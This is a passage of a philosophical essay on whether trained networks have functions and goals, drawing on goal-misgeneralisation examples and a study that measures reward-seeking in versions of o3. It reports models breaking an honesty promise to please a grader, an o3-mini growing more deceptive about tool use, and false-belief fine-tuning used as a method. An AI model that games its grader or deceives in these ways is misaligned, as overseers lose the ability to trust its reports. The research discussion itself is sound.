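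In one example, agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed them the order. The researchers then introduced a partner that always went in the wrong order. The agents followed it and did far worse than if they had moved at random, even though they could observe their scores falling. Other researchers had built these agents to study how agents learn from one another, and had not designed them to fail.

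The language model Gopher produced a similar result without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two variables and then works out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no variables, it tended to reply, "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first".

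They also describe a simple program that learns a traveller's preferences from her past flight choices by assigning weights to cost, stops and night travel. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 fit the same choices, so the program may later book her an expensive night flight. As with the two-weight network, a program can perform perfectly in training and still behave very differently later.

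Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to misgeneralise, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often it does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents that did well on levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal led to the same behaviour. On levels where the two goals required different behaviour, the agents still did well at the substitute, even though training had never used it as a reward. Their poor scores on the intended goal therefore came mainly from pursuing something else rather than from a loss of ability.

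### Models that follow the grader

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. Training a large language model can involve both, because the grader, the process that scores the model's answers, is never perfectly accurate. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

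In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure "reward-seeking", which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt works badly because a capable model may recognise the test and respond to being tested. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks that presented false claims as established facts. One copy of a model was trained on documents saying that the grader rewards completing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy was trained on documents saying the reverse. The documents described each party's preferences but not how AI models behave, so a model couldn't simply copy behaviour from them.

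The documents have to describe the two parties as having opposing preferences, because in early trials they described only one party's preferences and the models inferred that the others agreed. A model whose goal was to please users might then follow the grader's supposed taste because it inferred that users shared it. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

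They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish some code.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
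|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early version, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition; for the late version, they were about 68 times as high. The late version may simply have absorbed documents better. The researchers tested this with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. The models increasingly favoured the grader as training went on, but their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. This makes it more likely that the change was specific to the grader.

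The result is limited to unfinished versions of one model, tested mostly on coding tasks, and the trend varied in strength across evaluations. The documents made honesty more prominent in general, and both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out subtle differences between the documents about different parties. Their measure doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

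Other findings support the same conclusion. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive about its use of tools as training continued, while a comparison model became less so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing an internal representation of the grader in the newer Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. That experiment shows that the representation helps the model get rewards, which deceptive behaviour alone would not show.

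### What each account says the goal is

The accounts disagree about the late version of o3, and they also disagree about the CoinRun agent, but in a different way.

| What determines the goal | CoinRun agent | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin's history of learning from reward | Greater reward, which came from the coin | Greater reward, which came from the grader |
| The effects that stabilised its behaviour | Touching the coin or reaching the right-hand end | Doing the task well or satisfying the grader |
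| Present dispositions | Moving right | On the tested tasks, largely doing what it takes the grader to reward |
| Its designers' purpose | Getting the coin | Doing what users and developers want |

On Butlin's account, the CoinRun agent has the goal its designers intended, although its present behaviour indicates a different one. The account assigns o3 a goal that fits its behaviour but isn't what its designers intended. If reward is its goal, a model that breaks a promise to please its grader is doing what its learning promoted. But Butlin's account gives the early version of o3 the same goal, though its behaviour depended much less on the grader. It would also give that goal to a model that received the same kind of training but learned to follow its users instead. Butlin can accept this, since he isn't trying to describe what a system has in mind. His account explains why such systems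 act at all, but it can't be used to predict which of them will keep a promise.

Trying to identify which effects stabilised the behaviour runs into the problem of the two weights. When the grader worked as intended, good work and the grader's approval occurred together, so the history of reward favours neither. The grader's mistakes are more informative. If a model earned reward by cheating on a test, it received approval without good work, which is like training the small network to output 1 for the input (0, 1). Many such cases would be historical evidence that training favoured satisfying the grader, and would also fit the large effect of training gpt-oss-120b to cheat.

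Present dispositions give the most definite answer about the late version of o3, but only for conditions like those of the experiment. They also leave some doubt about error. The documents about the grader were false, so the model was following a mistaken belief about what would earn reward, as a thermostat responds to a candle held near its sensor. A disposition to please the grader also doesn't determine what a model will do when it believes no grader exists. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to be least reliable in those cases, because the approval the models were tracking is no longer defined.

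## Whether pluralism about function carries over to trained networks

Biologists use "function" in two senses, but this seldom misleads them. They use the two senses to answer different questions, context usually shows which one they mean, they don't infer one from the other without evidence, and both senses usually pick out the same function. These conditions might not hold for trained networks. For pluralism to carry over, they would also have to hold for goals, since much of the interest in trained networks is in what a whole system will pursue.

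### One question or two

The two questions are as distinct for components as they are for hearts. Someone can explain why training produced the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small without knowing how they help complete a sentence, or the reverse. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that learning from reward has the same mathematical form as natural selection. They describe a learner that picks responses at random, with probability proportional to each response's weight, and raises the weight of any response that succeeds. Suppose two responses each start with a weight of 1, and success raises the first to 2. The learner's chance of picking it rises from a half to two-thirds, just as one type of animal might grow from half of a population to two-thirds by leaving more offspring. The parallel is weaker for pretraining, where the text supplies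 the right answer and the model needn't try responses at random, but the training history still explains why a component is there.

The two kinds of claim are harder to separate for goals. A claim about why animals have hearts doesn't compete with a claim about how hearts work, but Butlin and Nagel both try to say what a system's goal is, and they disagree about the agent that ran past its coin. They appear to conflict only because "what is its goal?" can stand for two different questions, whose answers are both true. One question is why the agent learned to cross the level, which it did because crossing led to the coin and the coin earned the reward. The other is where the agent will go if someone moves the coin, which is usually the right-hand end.

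### Whether writers show which sense they mean

Researchers often make clear which sense of function they mean. Langosco and colleagues used separate terms for the objective they intended and the one their agents seemed to pursue, and Goldstein and Levinstein state that they mean a configuration's role during training.

People often say that a language model is "just a next-token predictor", where a token is a word or part of one. This slogan is ambiguous, because it could describe how developers trained the model, what it outputs at each step, or what it is for. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, calls it "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". That is true of the training and the output, but it doesn't settle what the model is for, and someone who asks it for jokes has a use other than prediction in mind.

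The word "agent" has a similar problem. Butlin notes that machine-learning researchers apply it to anything that undergoes reinforcement learning, so they call a system an agent even while it still chooses at random. On his own account, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. A reader can therefore infer from the word how researchers trained the system, but not whether it pursues anything yet. These are only examples, but they suggest that readers are most likely to miss the intended sense when people repeat a phrase outside the paper that explained it, as in the ENCODE headlines.

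### Inferring goals from training objectives

The word "just" in the slogan often marks an inference that, because developers trained the model to predict text, predicting text is all it does. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this matters because, if everyone believed it, people would find it hard to see how language models could be dangerous or be blamed for biased answers. Shanahan uses the slogan without meaning to belittle the models, and he finds it remarkable that predicting tokens is enough to solve new reasoning problems.

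Grzankowski and colleagues show what the slogan leaves out by comparing a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token. The first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. The examples the models trained on and the associations they learned can explain this difference, but their shared objective can't. The objective is only one part of a model's training history, and often not the part that explains what the model can do.

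It is risky to infer from a model's training on reward that it pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's choices depended much less on beliefs about the grader early in its training than later, although reinforcement learning had shaped both versions. People also reason in the other direction, from a model's present features to its training history. For example, they find a match between a model's activations and colours and conclude that training favoured the match.

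Biologists make inferences of both kinds, but they usually have independent reasons to trust them. For a network, such a reason would be evidence that its training examples distinguished one possible goal from another, as a few levels with the coin in random places did. Stating the objective in a sentence doesn't provide that evidence.

### What happens once the weights are fixed

In biology, selection continues to act on traits through their effects, which keeps a trait's present function close to its past one. A trait that stops being useful tends to decay, as the eyes of blind cavefish have. In a released network with fixed weights, a component that stops being useful stays exactly as it was. That it is intact is therefore no evidence that it still helps, and nothing removes it if it starts to do harm.

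After training, whether the historical and present-disposition theories assign the same function depends on how closely the conditions of use resemble those of training. Suppose two goals call for the same action in every training situation, but in only 60 per cent of the situations customers put the system in. A system that had learned the wrong goal would make no mistakes in training but would act wrongly 40 per cent of the time in use, and those errors would not change its weights.

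Developers retrain models and withdraw unpopular ones, which restores some of the agreement between the two verdicts. But they do this only at intervals, and withdrawing a whole model is a poor way to correct one mechanism inside it. This condition is therefore least likely to hold in unfamiliar situations, where people most need to know what a system will do. Nobody yet knows how often the two verdicts differ in practice.

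### Keeping, choosing or replacing the historical sense

A pluralist can accept all this and still say that pluralism carries over. The two accounts still answer different questions, and if writers leave the sense of "function" unclear or infer carelessly, the remedy is to state the sense and infer more carefully. This position keeps all the information that either account provides. But a pluralist can't rely on the two accounts agreeing about a trained network, so mistaking one sense for the other does more damage than it usually does in biology.

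Butlin thinks that agency requires a history of learning. He begins with a glacier, which affects its surroundings but can't do so correctly or incorrectly. An agent's behaviour can succeed or fail because the agent has goals, and he thinks those goals come from its past learning. He therefore rejects the view that a system stops being an agent once developers fix its weights and it can no longer learn. But the glacier example shows only that an agent needs some standard of success, which might come from people's use of the system or from the system's own needs.

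*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes replacing history with use, at least in explaining what a network's internal states represent, because interpretability researchers' concerns are "largely ahistorical". Two household products illustrate the difference between history and use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and its makers added colours and moulds to suit. Grzankowski and colleagues say it became a toy because both its use and its development changed. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers don't seem to have altered the basic formula for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. If deployment functions applied to household products, WD-40 would have the function of lubricating as soon as people used it that way.

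Language models look more like Play-Doh, since developers fine-tune them to answer questions and give advice. The accounts disagree about a model that a firm pretrains and then sells as a tutor without fine-tuning. Its use as a tutor sets a standard, because pupils are entitled to complain about wrong answers whatever the model's history. But use can't replace every other description of function, since a mechanism in o3 that computes what the grader rewards may not contribute to anything people deploy the model to do.

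In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski calls the choice between history and structure "a take-your-pick situation". He suggests in a footnote that people might settle a hard case by asking what they want the theory for. For instance, he could accept a definition that denies Swampman meaningful thoughts, because a being that could only arise by a miracle doesn't seem important for AI safety. Demski treats the historical and structural claims as rival definitions to choose between by weighing their drawbacks, whereas a pluralist thinks both claims can be true of one system.

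Choosing a definition by purpose risks letting people pick whichever one gives a convenient answer. A developer who wants to reassure customers could define a model's goal by its training objective, even when tests show that it does something else. The purpose can still determine which definition to use, as long as the conclusions drawn from that definition rest on the evidence.

### The objection from self-maintenance

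A more radical view is that networks have no functions or goals of their own, because they do not maintain themselves. On the organizational account of Mossio and colleagues, functions belong to the parts of self-maintaining systems. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which takes a similar view of living things, observes that the repair and goals of conventional machines "remain predominantly externally anchored".

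*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies this kind of argument to language models. It draws on enactive theories, which explain minds by the way living things sustain themselves through their own activity. On this view, an autonomous agent has to produce or sustain itself, get its norms from what it needs to keep going, and be the source of its own interactions with its surroundings. The paper's example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, which makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals bad, and it changes course accordingly. A hospital patient also has needs, but isn't acting when a nurse meets them.

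According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT does not sustain itself, since people and their equipment keep it running. Answering badly does not put it in danger of falling apart, and its standard of success comes from a loss function that is "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". It comes closest to meeting the third condition. Although it needs a prompt to start, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and tools and memory give it more control over what happens next. They conclude that it is an automaton, which carries out operations without having purposes. They accept that people can give it goals in ordinary language and that it can partly check its own results against them, but they deny that it is an autonomous agent. The further conclusion that its components have no functions of their own also requires the organizational account of function.

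The point about the loss function is less decisive than it looks, because once developers have fixed a model's weights, no loss function acts on what it writes. The external standard belongs to the model's history. A commenter on Demski's post distinguishes purposes that do not come from another being's purposes from purposes that do not depend on anyone's interpretation. A network could have purposes of only the second kind, since its developers' aims helped to shape it, but what it does when someone obstructs it doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that nothing is at stake for the network either way. That seems true, at least of a chatbot, and it narrows the dispute to whether a system needs something at stake to have a goal.

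In another reply from within the enactive debate, *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, Fred Cummins (2014) argues that the concept of agency is closely tied to the observer and how they frame a situation. (He is not the Cummins who analysed functions.) One could therefore treat a network as an agent in a particular inquiry without calling it autonomous. Organizational theorists would probably find this too permissive, because they want norms that don't depend on an observer.

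The organizational account might also allow more functions than the objection assumes. Mossio and colleagues explained reproductive traits by treating parents and offspring as one larger self-maintaining system. Similarly, a chatbot's answers attract subscribers, whose payments keep its servers running and pay for more training. If the company and its customers count as a self-maintaining system, the chatbot helps to maintain the system that maintains it, so it and perhaps its components could have functions within that system. These would be the functions of a part, like an organ's, and wouldn't give the chatbot a goal. One could dispute whether a company is the right sort of system, but a defender of the objection would have to explain why it isn't.

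Being artificial does not prevent a system from having norms. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses an enactive proposal for artificial agents whose patterns of sensing and moving would sustain themselves and so could ground norms. However, whether a system maintains itself matters little for predicting its behaviour, as the case of a homing torpedo illustrates.

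The table applies the five positions to a pretrained model that a firm sells as a tutor without further training, and to the network that learned to copy DQN's moves.

| Position | Is tutoring the model's function? | Does the copy have the original agent's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism carries over | Not in the historical sense, though it has a causal role in teaching | Not by its history, but yes by its dispositions |
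| History is indispensable | No, unless its training favoured tutoring | No |
| Use replaces history | Yes | The account covers functions, so the copy has whatever function people give it |
| The choice depends on purpose | Depends on what the answer is for | Depends on what the answer is for |
| Only self-maintaining systems qualify | Not as a function of its own | No, and neither did the original |

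### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

A system's training history helps predict its behavior in new settings mainly by suggesting what to test, and the tests can then settle questions the history leaves open. Nobody can try every question on the baseball model, but someone who knows what it was trained on would expect it to have trouble with questions about eggs before asking any. Similarly, a researcher who knows that the coin was always at the right-hand end in training knows to move it in a test.

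Some behaviour may fall outside both accounts. Take the earlier network with two weights and add a third input, *x₃*, with its own weight, *w₃*. Suppose *x₃* is 0 in every training example. The slope of the loss for *w₃* is twice the error multiplied by *x₃*, so it is always 0 and *w₃* never changes. If *w₃* starts at 0.4, the trained network still gives the correct output of 1 on every training example and on every test that repeats them. But when all three inputs are 1, it gives 1.4.

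The training examples show that nothing constrained *w₃*, which is a good reason to test it, but they don't show its value. Tests with *x₃* at 0 don't show that anything is wrong. One can read the weight directly in such a small network, but the weights of a large model mean little until someone has worked out what its components do, and researchers can do that for only some behaviour.

New conditions can also include additions to the model. Butlin imagines a model that is good at predicting how a user would respond to a remark. This ability is not a goal, but if developers add a way to rate possible conversations and choose remarks accordingly, the combined system could say things for the sake of what they lead to. Barandiaran and Almendros list memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other models as common additions. Neither the history of the original weights nor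 tests of the model alone would show how such a combined system behaves.

A network's training history and tests of its present behavior don't provide a standard for success in a new setting. Suppose a model that learned to produce outputs a grader rates highly is deployed where there is no grader. Researchers may correctly predict what it will do, but whether that counts as success depends on what its developers and users want, which they may not have decided.

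### What several definitions of "goal" show

The biological case shows that a word can have several non-equivalent definitions without confusing anyone, but other words with several definitions may still cause confusion. One way to check whether a word does is to ask which question each definition helps answer, and what mistake someone would make by substituting another definition.

Baker and colleagues do something like this for "representation". They consider several definitions rather than seeking a single one, and they set out what the loosest lets researchers study and what it misses. On that definition, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, which is enough for comparing the layers of a network. But a person whose glasses flip the image would reach left for something on her right. Her visual states would carry as much information as anyone's, so on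 the loose definition she would misrepresent nothing. Explaining her mistake requires a stricter definition.

"Goal" mostly passes this test. A historical definition helps explain why a system learned to act as it does and what would count as a failure to do what it learned. A dispositional definition helps predict what the system will do when something gets in its way, and the designers' purpose helps judge whether people got what they wanted. Barandiaran and Almendros also ask whether anything is good or bad for the system itself. Using one definition in place of another leads to particular mistakes, such as expecting the CoinRun agent to look for a coin that someone has moved.

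The concept is unclear when people can't say what difference their disagreement makes. Suppose two researchers agree about a system's training, test results, workings and uses, and about whether anything is at stake for it. If they still dispute its "real" goal but expect it to behave in the same way, they probably disagree only about a word. People change the meaning partway through an argument when they start by describing how a model learned and conclude that there are limits on what it can do, as in the argument that it is "just" a predictor.

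A definition can also be too coarse to answer the question at hand. A historical definition doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level, and adding more definitions of "goal" doesn't help. Retraining with the coin elsewhere would produce a different agent and wouldn't show what the first one's training had favoured. There may be no single answer for the first agent, and a list of what it does under each arrangement of the level would be more informative than naming a goal.
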